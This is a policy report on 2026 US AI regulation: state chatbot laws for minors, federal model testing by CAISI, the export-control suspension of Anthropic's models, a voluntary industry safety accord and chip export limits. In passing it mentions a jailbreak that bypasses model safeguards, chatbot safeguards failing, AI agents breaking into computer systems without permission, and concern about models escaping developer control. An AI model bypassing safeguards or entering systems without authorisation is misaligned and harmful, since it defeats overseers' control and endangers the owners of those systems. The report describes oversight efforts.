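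Nebraska enacted almost the same duties with no votes against. Senator Eliot Bostar's original bill, Nebraska Legislature's *Legislative Bill 1185* (2026), matches Idaho's law so closely, down to the three-hour reminders and the $500,000 ceiling, that both must have drawn on a common text. In March senators added it to LB 525, a bill Governor Jim Pillen had requested on who owns farm data. Nebraska Legislature's *Ag privacy bill amended to include AI protections, advanced* reports that Bostar argued that mistaking a chatbot for a person is dangerous for minors. Senator Tanya Storer promised to champion anything that protected children online.

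LB 525 passed 49 to 0, according to the Nebraska Legislature's *Ag privacy, AI protections for minors approved*, and the duties in its summary of the final bill are those Bostar had proposed. Including farm data protections probably helped. A senator who disliked the chatbot rules would have had to vote against those protections and against the governor, so the vote is a poor indicator of support for regulating chatbots. The comparison with Idaho suggests that putting a measure in a different bill can change the vote a great deal, even when its framing and obligations stay the same.

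In Nebraska, too, only the attorney general can enforce the chatbot rules. PRIA's *LB525*, a summary from a legislation tracker, notes that the law also shields AI model developers from liability for violations by separate companies that operate chatbots. Idaho has the same shield. If a small company builds a companion app on a large lab's model and the app breaks the rules, the state can pursue the small company but can't use this law against the lab.

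Georgia's SB 540 and Iowa's SF 2417 also take effect in 2027. Both require operators to disclose that the chatbot is AI, adopt a crisis protocol and take extra precautions with minors, according to Tobey and colleagues' comparison of state laws. The definitions in Iowa, Idaho and Nebraska cover chatbots that simulate human conversation, even if they are not built to sustain a relationship.

Georgia's law is stricter in some respects. It requires a crisis protocol with steps for users who show repeated or severe signs of crisis, while Idaho requires only a protocol that refers people to help. Engine, a group that lobbies for start-ups, reports in its survey *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) that Georgia's law also covers chatbots embedded in other platforms. Idaho exempts a chatbot that is only a feature of another product, so a social network could add one there without coming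 under the law. Engine complains that a company with users in a dozen states can face a dozen sets of obligations. That complaint is fair for Georgia and Idaho, but much less so for Idaho and Nebraska, whose laws are more alike.

### Age checks and parental control

Any law with special rules for minors has to settle how companies identify them. Idaho's rules apply only if the operator has "actual knowledge or reasonable certainty" that a user is under 18. Miller pointed out that the bill doesn't specify how a service should determine age. The knowledge requirement spares adults from showing identification, but it also gives companies a reason not to ask users their age. A 14-year-old who enters a false birth date may get none of the protections for minors.

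Georgia and Colorado instead require "commercially reasonable" methods of estimating age, which could mean inferring it from how someone uses the service. Georgia requires this only where it is proportionate to the risk of a child reaching features that can generate sexual content. A Michigan bill, SB 760, would go further and make chatbot providers verify ages. Verification is harder for a child to evade, but a company can't pick out the children without checking everyone, so adults also have to hand over an identity document or a face scan before a private conversation. This raises concerns about privacy and free speech.

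The parties do not split neatly over age checks, with Republicans demanding them and Democrats resisting. Colorado is a Democratic trifecta, and Georgia was a Republican one when it passed its law. The Future of Privacy Forum lists a Democrat, Senator Polehanki, as lead sponsor of the Michigan bill, which passed the state Senate in April. The sharper split is among Republicans. Social conservatives such as Josh Hawley want companies to verify ages, while free-market conservatives like those at the Idaho Freedom Foundation object even to a law that requires no age checks.

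Legislators are similarly divided over parental control. Tools that let parents manage an account are easy for conservatives to accept because they leave the decision with the family, and Democratic states commonly require them too. Bans override parents. Connecticut, a Democratic trifecta, forbids offering minors a companion chatbot if it is reasonably foreseeable that the chatbot is capable of certain harmful interactions. Hawley's federal bill would bar minors from companion chatbots altogether. A sponsor in a Republican state will probably find more votes for parental tools than for a ban, though a ban also protects children whose parents don't use the tools.

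The parties may differ more over who can sue. Oregon, a Democratic trifecta, lets individuals sue companies under its chatbot law, and Engine warned that this would invite bad-faith claims against small firms. Idaho and Nebraska ruled out such suits. But a Republican in Tennessee proposed letting people sue for much larger sums, so this difference isn't consistent.

### Tennessee's four bills

Tennessee legislators considered four chatbot bills in 2026, all prompted at least partly by reports of chatbots harming vulnerable people. The bills were framed similarly, but their obligations varied greatly.

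The harshest measure was SB 1493, which the Republican senator Becky Massey introduced in Tennessee in December 2025. Under the bill, knowingly training an AI system in any of eight ways would have been a Class A felony, which carries 15 to 60 years in prison in Tennessee. One was training it to encourage suicide, but others were far more ordinary, such as training it to "provide emotional support, including through open-ended conversations with a user", as quoted by PPC Land. Almost every general-purpose chatbot does that to some extent, so the bill could have exposed the staff of every major AI company to prosecution. According to Engine, it also provided for damages of $150,000 in private lawsuits and let courts order a company to shut down or retrain a model.

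Tennessee did not enact this felony, although Engine reported that it had. The Senate amended the bill on the floor and passed it by 27 votes to 0 on 23 April 2026, according to PRIA's *SB 1493*. According to FastDemocracy's *SB 1493*, the version that became law in May requires only a study of AI, due by 31 January 2027. The mistake is easy to make because the bill became law under its original number. The unanimous vote was for the study, so we can't infer from it how many senators would have supported the felony.

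The Tennessee Advisory Commission on Intergovernmental Relations (TACIR), a state research body, has to write the study. TACIR's *Research Plan* (2026) gives the official account of what happened to all four bills.

| Bill | What it would have done | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1493 (Massey, Republican) | Made it a felony to knowingly train AI in ways that might cause certain harms | Became a study |
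| SB 1700 (Akbari, Democrat) | Barred operators from offering minors chatbots that could encourage self-harm, violence or crime | Became a second study, to follow the first |
| SB 2171 / HB 1898 (Yager and Zachary, Republicans) | Made developers write safety plans and report incidents to the attorney general | Passed the House, failed in the Senate |
| Mental health chatbot bill (Walley, Republican) | Barred chatbots from posing as qualified mental health professionals | Became law as a ban |

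Only the narrowest of the four became a law that imposes a duty on companies. Even that one met resistance in committee, where Senator Bo Watson worried that its wording, which covered anyone who "develops or deploys" such a system, could apply to AI developers and stifle innovation, according to LexBlog.

SB 1700 would have imposed a duty close to the one Connecticut enacted. A ban that depends on what a chatbot could do is hard to comply with because no developer can rule out every harmful reply. Connecticut's legislature accepted that burden, while Tennessee's asked for more research. Akbari's bill may also have suffered because she is a Democrat in a heavily Republican legislature, but the bill from Massey, a Republican, had the same outcome.

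HB 1898 offered the most to people worried about advanced AI. It was titled the Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act, and 15 of its 16 sponsors were Republicans, according to LegiScan's *TN HB1898*. It would have required child safety policies from companies whose AI tools minors use. It would also have required plans for "catastrophic risks" from the most dangerous systems, StateScoop reported. The White House helped amend the bill, but it still did not pass the Senate. Putting child protection in the title was not enough to get a duty on frontier developers through a Republican legislature, though the bill did pass the House, which is further than most such bills have gone in Republican states.

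The studies might still lead to legislation. TACIR planned to interview AI companies, clinicians, children's advocates and officials from other states, and to recommend ways to reduce the risks. Its final report is due before the commission in January 2027, early enough for legislators to use it in that year's session. A study can help a sponsor support and narrow a bill, but it can also give colleagues who did not want the bill an acceptable reason to delay it.

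### Florida, Utah and the federal bills

Governor Ron DeSantis made an AI bill of rights a priority for Florida's 2026 session. Republicans controlled both chambers, but the bill stalled in the state House. Pluribus News' *AI legislation falters as White House applies pressure* reported that this happened after the Trump administration opposed the bill, though the timing doesn't prove that the opposition caused it to stall. In Florida, a popular framing and the governor's support weren't enough to get the chamber's leaders to act.

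The child safety exemption in Trump's December 2025 order concerned only what Congress should preempt. It did not stop White House officials from lobbying legislators against a bill before it became law.

Republican Representative Doug Fiefia sponsored two bills in the same session of the Utah legislature. One, which passed the House, required hourly reminders for minors using companion chatbots and limits on sexual and self-harm content. The other, HB 286, was the transparency bill that the White House opposed. It stalled in the Utah House, even though Fiefia also presented it as a way to "keep our kids safe".

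Republican leaders said they were unwilling to regulate how companies develop the technology, according to a Utah News Dispatch story republished by Route Fifty. House Speaker Mike Schultz said he understood the administration's concern about states legislating on national security. ParentsRISE!, a group that includes parents who lost children to online harms, replied that HB 286 wouldn't tell companies how to build anything and complained that the White House had offered no specific objections or amendments. The bill failed despite the support of bereaved parents, who are among the most sympathetic advocates a child safety bill can have.

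The chatbot bill also passed the House but did not become law. Utah is not on the list of states with companion chatbot laws that Tobey and colleagues published in September, so the bill probably died in the Senate.

The most direct attempt in Congress to regulate companion chatbots is the GUARD Act, which Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025. It would bar minors from using companion chatbots and require chatbot providers to verify every user's age. TACIR wrote in June 2026 that the federal government had passed no significant AI legislation, so the bill had not become law by then.

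The Kids Online Safety Act, which is older and mainly concerns social media, would require platforms to take reasonable care that their design doesn't harm minors. The Senate passed a version by 91 votes to 3 in July 2024, but the House never voted on it, so its sponsors had to reintroduce it in the next Congress. They will have to do so again if both chambers haven't passed it by early January 2027, and the same deadline applies to the GUARD Act.

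These bills require much more than the TAKE IT DOWN Act does. A platform can comply with a removal request by deleting a file. A duty of care requires it to judge how its whole design affects children, and age verification changes how every customer signs up. The president's wife also supported the TAKE IT DOWN Act, so we can't attribute its success entirely to its modest requirements.

Provisions attached to federal child safety bills can also hold them up. In March 2026 the White House published what it wanted in a federal AI framework, and Engine thought the document had begun to tie AI policy to the more contentious question of children's safety online. If negotiators offer child protection in exchange for preemption of state laws, a bill that most members support can stall for years.

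### What these laws do beyond protecting children

The chatbot laws presented as child protection also protect adults. Toews told the Idaho committee that his bill was written for children but would help everyone in the state, and this is true of several of its main duties. An adult in Idaho who is thinking of suicide should get a referral to a crisis service, and an adult who might mistake a chatbot for a person should be told that it isn't one. The TAKE IT DOWN Act also covers adults. A drafter may find it easier to get a duty passed for all users if it follows naturally from a child's case than if it is presented as consumer protection.

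All 12 laws that Tobey and colleagues compared require a crisis protocol, but how much the protocols help depends on their details. Oregon requires operators to use clinical best practice to decide what else the chatbot should do when a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after receiving a hotline number. Hawaii requires evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation. Idaho requires neither, so an operator there could comply with a protocol that works badly. That matters because, as TACIR notes, chatbot safeguards have often failed, sometimes even when users weren't trying to get round them.

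Testing is the largest gap. Idaho's law doesn't require a company to test a chatbot before release, measure how often its safeguards fail, or report incidents to the state. The attorney general will have to learn of violations from complaints, journalists or his own investigations. The audits required by California's September 2026 law go much further, but Democrats control that state.

People whose main concern is catastrophic risk have good reason to consider these laws irrelevant. None of them would stop a company from training a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, or require the company to check whether its model could. Idaho also exempts tools designed mainly for developers and researchers, systems a business uses internally, and services sold under enterprise contracts, which are the settings where companies give the most capable models the most freedom to act. The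 shield for model developers puts responsibility on the company that offers the chatbot to the public, while catastrophic risk depends largely on decisions made by the company that trains the model.

Supporters can reply that these measures are a first step. An attorney general's office that investigates chatbots will need staff who understand how models behave and know which documents to demand from a company. Courts will have to decide what counts as a "reasonable measure" for controlling an AI system. Legislators will have seen that a duty on AI companies did not drive the industry away, which should make the next duty easier to defend.

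I find the reply about capacity more convincing for some states than for others. Colorado's attorney general published proposed rules for its chatbot law in August 2026, and writing rules forces an office to learn the subject. Idaho's law doesn't call for rules or regular reports and provides no money for staff, and the state can't gain any enforcement experience before July 2027 in any case. The FTC is learning to police the removal of images, which has little to do with judging whether a model is dangerous.

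Passing child-protection measures could also make broader AI laws less likely, rather than setting a precedent for them. Utah's leaders promised to pass Fiefia's chatbot bill while "studying" his transparency bill, and a legislature that has passed something for children may feel less pressure to do anything harder. Connecticut avoided this problem by putting its chatbot rules and its whistleblower protections for staff of frontier developers into a single bill, SB 5. However, Democrats controlled both chambers there, and Tennessee's HB 1898, which had a similar combination, failed.

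## Government testing of AI models presented as national security

State chatbot laws barely regulate the most capable AI models, but federal officials have been testing those models since 2024. The programme began under Joe Biden as a safety measure and continued after his AI order ended. By the summer of 2026 the Trump administration, which had promised to leave the industry alone, was deciding when two leading labs could release their newest models. It justified its interventions mainly on national security grounds, and Congress did not vote on any of them.

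### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

According to the law firm Linklaters, Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI, imposed testing and reporting requirements on developers. Separately, the AI Safety Institute announced voluntary agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 to test their models before and after release. Trump's repeal of the order in January 2025 ended the requirements, but the agreements continued.

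In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that people had used "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security. Yet he cited national security to justify keeping most of the office's work. CAISI would still sign voluntary agreements with developers, test models for dangerous capabilities and help industry write voluntary standards. It stayed inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the department's measurement and standards agency.

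Lutnick dropped "safety" from CAISI's name and told it to focus on "demonstrable risks", giving cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. Carvao (2025) read the new name as a turn from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and global competition. The rest of the mandate supports that reading, since CAISI must also look for backdoors in foreign models and help to resist foreign regulation of American technology. Demonstrable risks are presumably ones that testers can show today, so the mandate is poorly suited to the concern that a later model might escape its developer's control.

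The office has little money. Congress gave it up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). By comparison, the Commerce bureau that polices exports had $122 million for enforcement and was asking for $301 million, as S&P Global (2026) reported.

CAISI nevertheless signed up more companies than its predecessor. In May 2026 it announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, bringing the total to five (NIST, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). It had renegotiated the two older agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to the trade outlet MeriTalk, and had a new director, Chris Fall. *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer* (Tillipman, 2026) notes that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 assessments, some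 of them on unreleased models. In March it had agreed to support the platform federal agencies use to try out AI systems.

Most of the testing programme survived the change of government, but the duties on developers did not. Public access to the results was less secure. In June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing on its assessments while they carried out a new executive order; the testing continued.

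### The administration's steps in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had much stronger cybersecurity abilities than earlier systems, which also made it a potential hacking tool. The administration responded over the next few months with measures that varied widely in legal force.

| Date | Measure | Legal basis | Who can enforce it | If a company refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
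| 2 June | Executive order inviting developers to give officials early access to models | The president's general authority; no specific statute | Nobody | The order sets no penalty, but officials have pointed to export controls |
| 12 June | Licence requirement for foreign access to two Anthropic models | Export control law | Commerce Department | The company breaks federal law |
| 26 June | Limited first release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 | None; the government asked | Nobody | No stated penalty |
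| 29 September | White House accord with six companies | None; the companies promised | Nobody | No penalty |
| 3 December | Dates for carrying out the accord | None; the companies agreed | Nobody | No penalty |

Trump had planned to sign the June order on 21 May, with technology executives in the Oval Office. He called off the ceremony hours beforehand, saying he disliked "certain aspects" of the text. The cancellation reportedly followed calls from David Sacks and other industry figures (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). Some opponents feared that a voluntary review would become a licensing system. The version he signed twelve days later cut the period of government access from 90 days to 30.

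The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave officials 60 days to set up a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations and a voluntary framework for developers. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, would use the test to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Under the framework, developers of those models could give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing a model to other "trusted partners", and could help officials choose the partners. Trusted partners may get a model before the public does, so the wait for a general release could be longer than 30 days.

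Trump included a clause stating that nothing in the framework authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". He probably had no choice, because the order cites no statute that would support such a requirement. Just Security, a legal journal, argued that courts would quickly block one that Congress had not authorised.

The threshold concerns only cyber capabilities. A model that was mediocre at hacking but could help someone make a pathogen would not be a covered frontier model. CAISI can still test for biological risks under its own agreements, but the order gave the key decision to the NSA and left CAISI's parent agency with a consulting role.

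Developers still had reasons to take part. OpenAI promised within days to give early access, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the order "gets the balance right". According to Tillipman, the big labs cooperate because they all sell to the government and want to sell more. They had also just seen the Pentagon label Anthropic a supply chain risk after a contract dispute. The government then ordered every agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, although a court temporarily blocked both moves.

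An agency can give a bidder a higher score for having gone through the government's tests, and later make the tests a condition of bidding. Its contractors may then demand the same of their AI suppliers. Tillipman points to cloud computing, where federal security guidelines became a practical requirement for selling to agencies and eventually became law. As of June, this was only a prediction about AI contracts. The administration made a more direct threat ten days after the order.

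### The export control letter to Anthropic

On the afternoon of 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department about Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its two most powerful models. The company needed a licence before any foreign national, including its own employees, could use them inside or outside the United States. It had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones that quickly, so it switched off both models for everyone.

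Officials and Anthropic disagree about the danger. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the letter gave no details, but that the company understood the concern to be a "jailbreak", a way to bypass a model's safeguards. Anthropic said it had seen a demonstration in which the technique exposed a few minor, known software flaws, and had found that other public models could spot them too. It added that the government had helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch.

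Jeffrey Kessler heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce bureau that runs export controls. He told a House committee in July that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of what might happen if the models spread. Asked who had done the analysis, he said assessment was the job of CAISI, another part of the department. He would neither confirm nor deny a report that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House about the models' guardrails. The government has not published its evidence, so outsiders cannot judge whether the letter was proportionate. Kessler's answer also matters for voluntary testing, because a company that shares a model with CAISI may be supplying grounds for an order against itself.

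BIS used an "is informed" letter, which privately notifies one company that it needs a licence. BIS has often sent such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* called the breadth of this one unprecedented, and Lawfare identified it as the first use of export controls on access to an AI model.

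Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains why the legal basis is doubtful. Commerce cited a regulation on military-intelligence uses by a list of countries that includes Russia and China, but applied the letter to foreigners from everywhere. It also had to treat using a model as an export. Sharing controlled technology with a foreigner in the United States can count as an export to that person's country, but only if the sharing "releases" the technology. Someone who types a question into Fable sees the answer but never the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. BIS itself wrote in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release.

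Commerce could reply that users can copy a model's abilities by training another system on its answers, a technique called distillation. But the export rules do not treat sharing finished software with a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though people can reverse-engineer its source code.

Putting the models on the government's list of controlled items would have been sounder. Biden's officials had written a rule that would have created a category for model weights, but Trump's Commerce Department rescinded it in May 2025, calling it a burden on innovation. Without that rule, the department relied on a private letter to one firm.

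The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the models' outputs are "informational materials". Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, so a court may not rule on the question.

Lutnick had already softened the restrictions. A letter of 26 June allowed certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). Lutnick credited Anthropic with "significant progress" on the risks in a letter described by Fortune (2026). He lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June after the company agreed to several conditions, including that it would proactively look for security problems, DW reported. Fable returned worldwide on 1 July.

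The letter was the only one of the 2026 measures that legally bound a company. Commerce based its content on the power it had available, export law, which concerns foreigners. Officials could not use that law to make Anthropic fix a safeguard, and a lab able to check its users' nationality could have kept serving the same model to Americans. The shutdown was worldwide because Anthropic had no such check. A developer that builds one will be better placed to keep serving Americans if it receives a similar letter, but the check will not make them any safer.

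### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

OpenAI faced a similar decision two weeks after the letter. It had planned to release its GPT-5.6 models openly on 26 June. At the government's request, it offered them only to a small group of partners, whose names it had given to officials. Altman announced this as "bad news". According to the risk consultancy RANE (2026), the company said it did not believe such a process "should become the long-term default", but that cooperating was the best way to secure a wider release. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a wider release.

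No law required OpenAI to wait, and no official is known to have threatened it. But Anthropic's models were still offline when OpenAI made its announcement. Ami Bera, a California Democrat, later asked Kessler whether the government could compel the next lab to come forward, and Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they ignored the route in the June order.

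That route remains largely hidden. The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August and declined to publish it, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. Two months later, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), a Lawfare article by the same author, listed basic questions that were still unanswered: which models the framework covers, who has seen it, and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question could matter to the UK's AI Security Institute, which helped test Fable before its launch.

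### The September accord and its deadlines

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of major AI firms presented a 308-word voluntary pact signed by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) summarises the companies' promises as internal controls, audits and oversight by their boards. At the presentation, the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

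The pact had no dates until officials met the companies on 3 December. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor "to monitor model safety". It must also announce how it will put its internal controls in place, and those controls must meet minimum standards by 31 January 2027. The wording on boards is weaker, as each company "will aim to" have an independent board committee review compliance by that date, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post.

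The accord covers a risk that the June order leaves out. The internal controls are supposed to monitor models' "alignment", meaning whether they behave as their developers intend, and to keep the models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. This promise is useful because AI agents had repeatedly broken into systems without permission over the previous year.

The companies' commitment to be audited is still only a promise. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a company that misses a deadline faces no penalty. Each company chooses and pays its own auditor, and the terms Reuters reported do not require the auditor's findings to be published. A company could meet the December deadline by hiring an auditor to check very little. Microsoft, which lets CAISI test its models, has not signed.

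The White House was considering whether to turn the accord into binding regulation, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Regulators could then borrow definitions and deadlines that the industry had already accepted. But the companies can also cite voluntary audits as proof that mandatory ones are unnecessary.

### Speed and discretion

The administration denies that it is regulating AI. The law firm King & Spalding reported that, around the time of the June order, the White House said it was not overseeing models, because doing so would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation". The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) describes the order as protecting government networks and critical infrastructure while keeping the country ahead in AI. Kessler expects more rules on releasing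 frontier models, but told the House committee that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

Speed is the best argument for this approach. Officials went from learning about Mythos to restricting its successor in under three months, while Congress was still holding hearings and circulating drafts. An ordinary regulation would have required public notice and a comment period, during which anyone could have used the models. Kessler's bureau did not need approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications.

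Some secrecy is also reasonable. If the NSA published its test questions, developers could train models to do well or badly on them, and attackers might learn from them. Tillipman, who criticises the framework, accepts this but objects that the government has also classified the threshold and the reasons for a decision. The order gives a company no right to see or challenge its assessment.

Conner mainly fears that officials will abuse their power. They could name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out its Democratic counterpart, and nobody outside would know. They could also delay one company's model while letting a rival's through. Both cases are hypothetical, but the administration was already fighting Anthropic in court when it restricted the company's models. Conner concedes that the restriction may have been legitimate, and that another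 administration might have done the same. Without published reasons, it is impossible to tell whether officials restricted a model for security or because of a grudge.

Critics on the right describe the system in much the same way. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls it a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". The American Enterprise Institute argues that government licensing tends to protect established firms from newcomers, and prefers standards that emerge from industry practice. RANE warns that limits on releases could slow American companies and help their Chinese competitors. In the House hearing, the Democrat Gregory Meeks objected to policy made through private letters, and Keith Self, a Texas Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies before funding more enforcement.

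This agreement is of limited use to someone drafting a bill, because those who share it want different laws. AEI wants the government to stop vetting models, while Conner wants Congress to authorise temporary restrictions, limited by mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a power for Congress to override the president. Tillipman would have CAISI publish the testing method and accredit outside testers, with the NSA contributing classified details in an annex. Anthropic also said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, through a process set by statute that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". A bill along these lines could win over people who object to the present system's secrecy, but it would lose the support of those who object to the vetting itself.

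Presenting AI testing as national security seems to have worked with the executive branch mainly because officials could already act through export law and federal purchasing. It has not yet led to a new legal requirement that developers submit models for testing. In the states, it can even count against a bill, as the Utah House speaker's response to HB 286 suggests.

Measures that depend on officials' discretion are also easy to undo. Lutnick began and ended the controls on Anthropic by letter. The June order is as easy to revoke as Biden's was, and a later president can ignore the accord. CAISI exists in its present form because a commerce secretary chose to keep it.

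### The bill to put CAISI into law

Jay Obernolte's CAISI bill would remove that last weakness by establishing the office in statute, so that closing it would take another act of Congress. The bill would also rename the office again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation, which keeps the initials but replaces "standards" with "security". The House Science Committee approved the bill unanimously on 25 June 2026, while Fable was still offline.

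The members agreed partly by postponing the argument about money. The bill authorises $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032, twice the maximum CAISI could receive in 2026. Obernolte called his own figure "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, but withdrew that amendment and another that would have lifted a cap on how many "critical technical experts" the office may hire. Brian Babin, the Texas Republican who chairs the committee, supported a higher budget but did not want to endanger the bill's progress. An authorisation only permits spending, so Congress would still have to provide the money each year.

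A unanimous vote for an office that tests AI models by agreement with companies is only limited evidence of support for mandatory testing. The same committee also approved a programme for tracking flaws in AI systems and resources for documenting models, both voluntary. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would require far more of companies than the testing office would.

Committee approval is only an early step, and Obernolte spoke in June of settling the budget before "some floor action". He had also put the same provision into his draft with Lori Trahan, which would preempt many state AI laws. CAISI's legal footing could therefore become a bargaining chip in the much harder fight over preemption. The standalone bill also has only until early January 2027 to pass both chambers.

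## Chip export controls in the annual defence bill

Limits on selling advanced AI chips to China are a good test of the national security frame because Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips, lobbied against them while Trump, though undecided, was loosening them. In December 2025 congressional negotiators dropped one such measure, the GAIN AI Act, from the annual defence bill, the NDAA. A year later, leaders of both chambers had reportedly agreed to put three tougher bills into the next NDAA, though neither chamber had voted on the final text.

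### Why chip limits count as a safety measure

Training a frontier model takes many thousands of specialised chips, and only a few firms can design or make them. Speakers at an April 2026 briefing held by FDD Action (2026), a hawkish lobbying group, argued that "compute is power" and that the United States and its allies still decide who can get it. A country short of chips will probably train fewer powerful models and finish them later. For people worried about catastrophic risk, that means fewer developers whose safeguards they have to trust, and more time before a hostile government can use such a model in a cyberattack. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) describes the official concern more narrowly, citing the chips' value to malicious actors and rival militaries.

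Nvidia and Trump administration officials told Axios (*Congress blinks on AI and China national security fears*, 2025) that selling chips to China is good for security, because Chinese companies will then rely on American technology instead of Huawei's. If they are right, strict controls will speed up the growth of a Chinese chip industry that Washington can't restrict.

There is also reason to doubt that chip controls are safety measures, since they put no duty on American AI developers. A lab in California could train a dangerous model however strict the controls were. The GAIN AI Act might have sped up development at home by giving American buyers priority for chips. Some groups that favour AI safeguards still support the controls. Americans for Responsible Innovation endorsed all three of the 2026 bills, and its president, Brad Carson, argued for them by saying that American leadership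 was at risk (Rocco, *Senate NDAA Takes Major Step to Strengthen AI Chip Export Controls*).

### The GAIN AI Act and the H200

In April 2025 the Trump administration blocked sales to China of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to fall just below the export limits. It allowed them again in July, the same month its AI Action Plan called for denying advanced computing power to foreign adversaries. In December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, the company's second-best AI chip. Researchers at Georgetown University calculated that the H200 had nearly ten times the processing performance that the 2023 rules allowed for a comparable chip, according to The Edge Singapore.

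Trump also imposed a 25% tariff on chip imports, which some commentators see as a fee for permission to sell to China. The Congressional Research Service calls the legal basis for such a fee debatable. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and a statute bars the Commerce Department's export bureau from charging for licences.

Senator Jim Banks wrote the GAIN AI Act so that Republicans could support it without attacking President Trump's chip export policy. It would have required chipmakers to offer their advanced AI chips to American customers before selling them to China or other countries under an arms embargo, but it wouldn't have banned any sales. A supporter at Americans for Responsible Innovation told Axios that the bill let Congress regain some control over exports "without going against the president's H20 policy". Banks's spokesperson said the senator trusted Trump's judgment.

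The Senate passed the measure in October 2025 as part of its NDAA for fiscal 2026. The House bill had no similar provision, according to the legal news site Mondaq, so negotiators from the two chambers had to decide whether to keep it. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met privately with Republican senators in early December. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, skipped the meeting and told reporters that Huang was not "an objective, credible source" on sales to China (Fortune (2025)). By then the negotiators had already left the measure out. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025) called this a massive win for the company. The White House had reportedly resisted the measure too (The Hill, reposted by Spiegelstuff (2025)).

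The bill failed despite Banks's careful framing, but part of its content survived elsewhere. His office says the Commerce Department's January 2026 rule on H200 sales adopted the bill's core principles (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). Banks has an interest in saying so, and Commerce could still withdraw the rule.

### What stayed in the fiscal 2026 law

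Other AI and China provisions did become law when Trump signed the NDAA on 18 December 2025. The most important was probably the FIGHT China Act, which restricts American investment in China. Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, listed it among his committee's successes in the bill (Senate Banking Committee, *ICYMI*, 2025). Its backers made the same security argument as Banks in the same negotiations over the bill. One difference is that the GAIN AI Act threatened the sales of a single very rich company, which gave that company a strong reason to fight it.

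Less noticed provisions dealt with the Pentagon's own use of AI. MeriTalk reported that the defence secretary had to write a department-wide policy for using AI and machine learning securely. The policy had to include training to help staff recognise and reduce the particular vulnerabilities of AI systems. These provisions met little resistance partly because they bind a government department rather than companies. They could still influence AI developers indirectly, since several of the largest sell to the Pentagon.

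The Senate Armed Services Committee's text for fiscal 2027 would affect those developers more directly. It would stop contractors from using Defense Department data to train commercial AI and would require competition in buying AI services, according to Traders Union's *Senate NDAA markup adds Warren-backed housing and contractor transparency measures*.

### Three tougher bills

Trump's approval of the H200 led some House Republicans to propose a more direct check on chip sales. Brian Mast of Florida, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act on 19 December 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump’s H200 Approval*, 2025). He modelled it on Congress's reviews of arms sales. According to Lawfare, David Sacks, then the White House AI czar, criticised the bill, and conservative influencers attacked it. The attacks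 may have backfired, as a source quoted in *House GOP Pushes Bill to Control AI Chip Shipments to China* said that a coordinated media campaign had improved the bill's chances.

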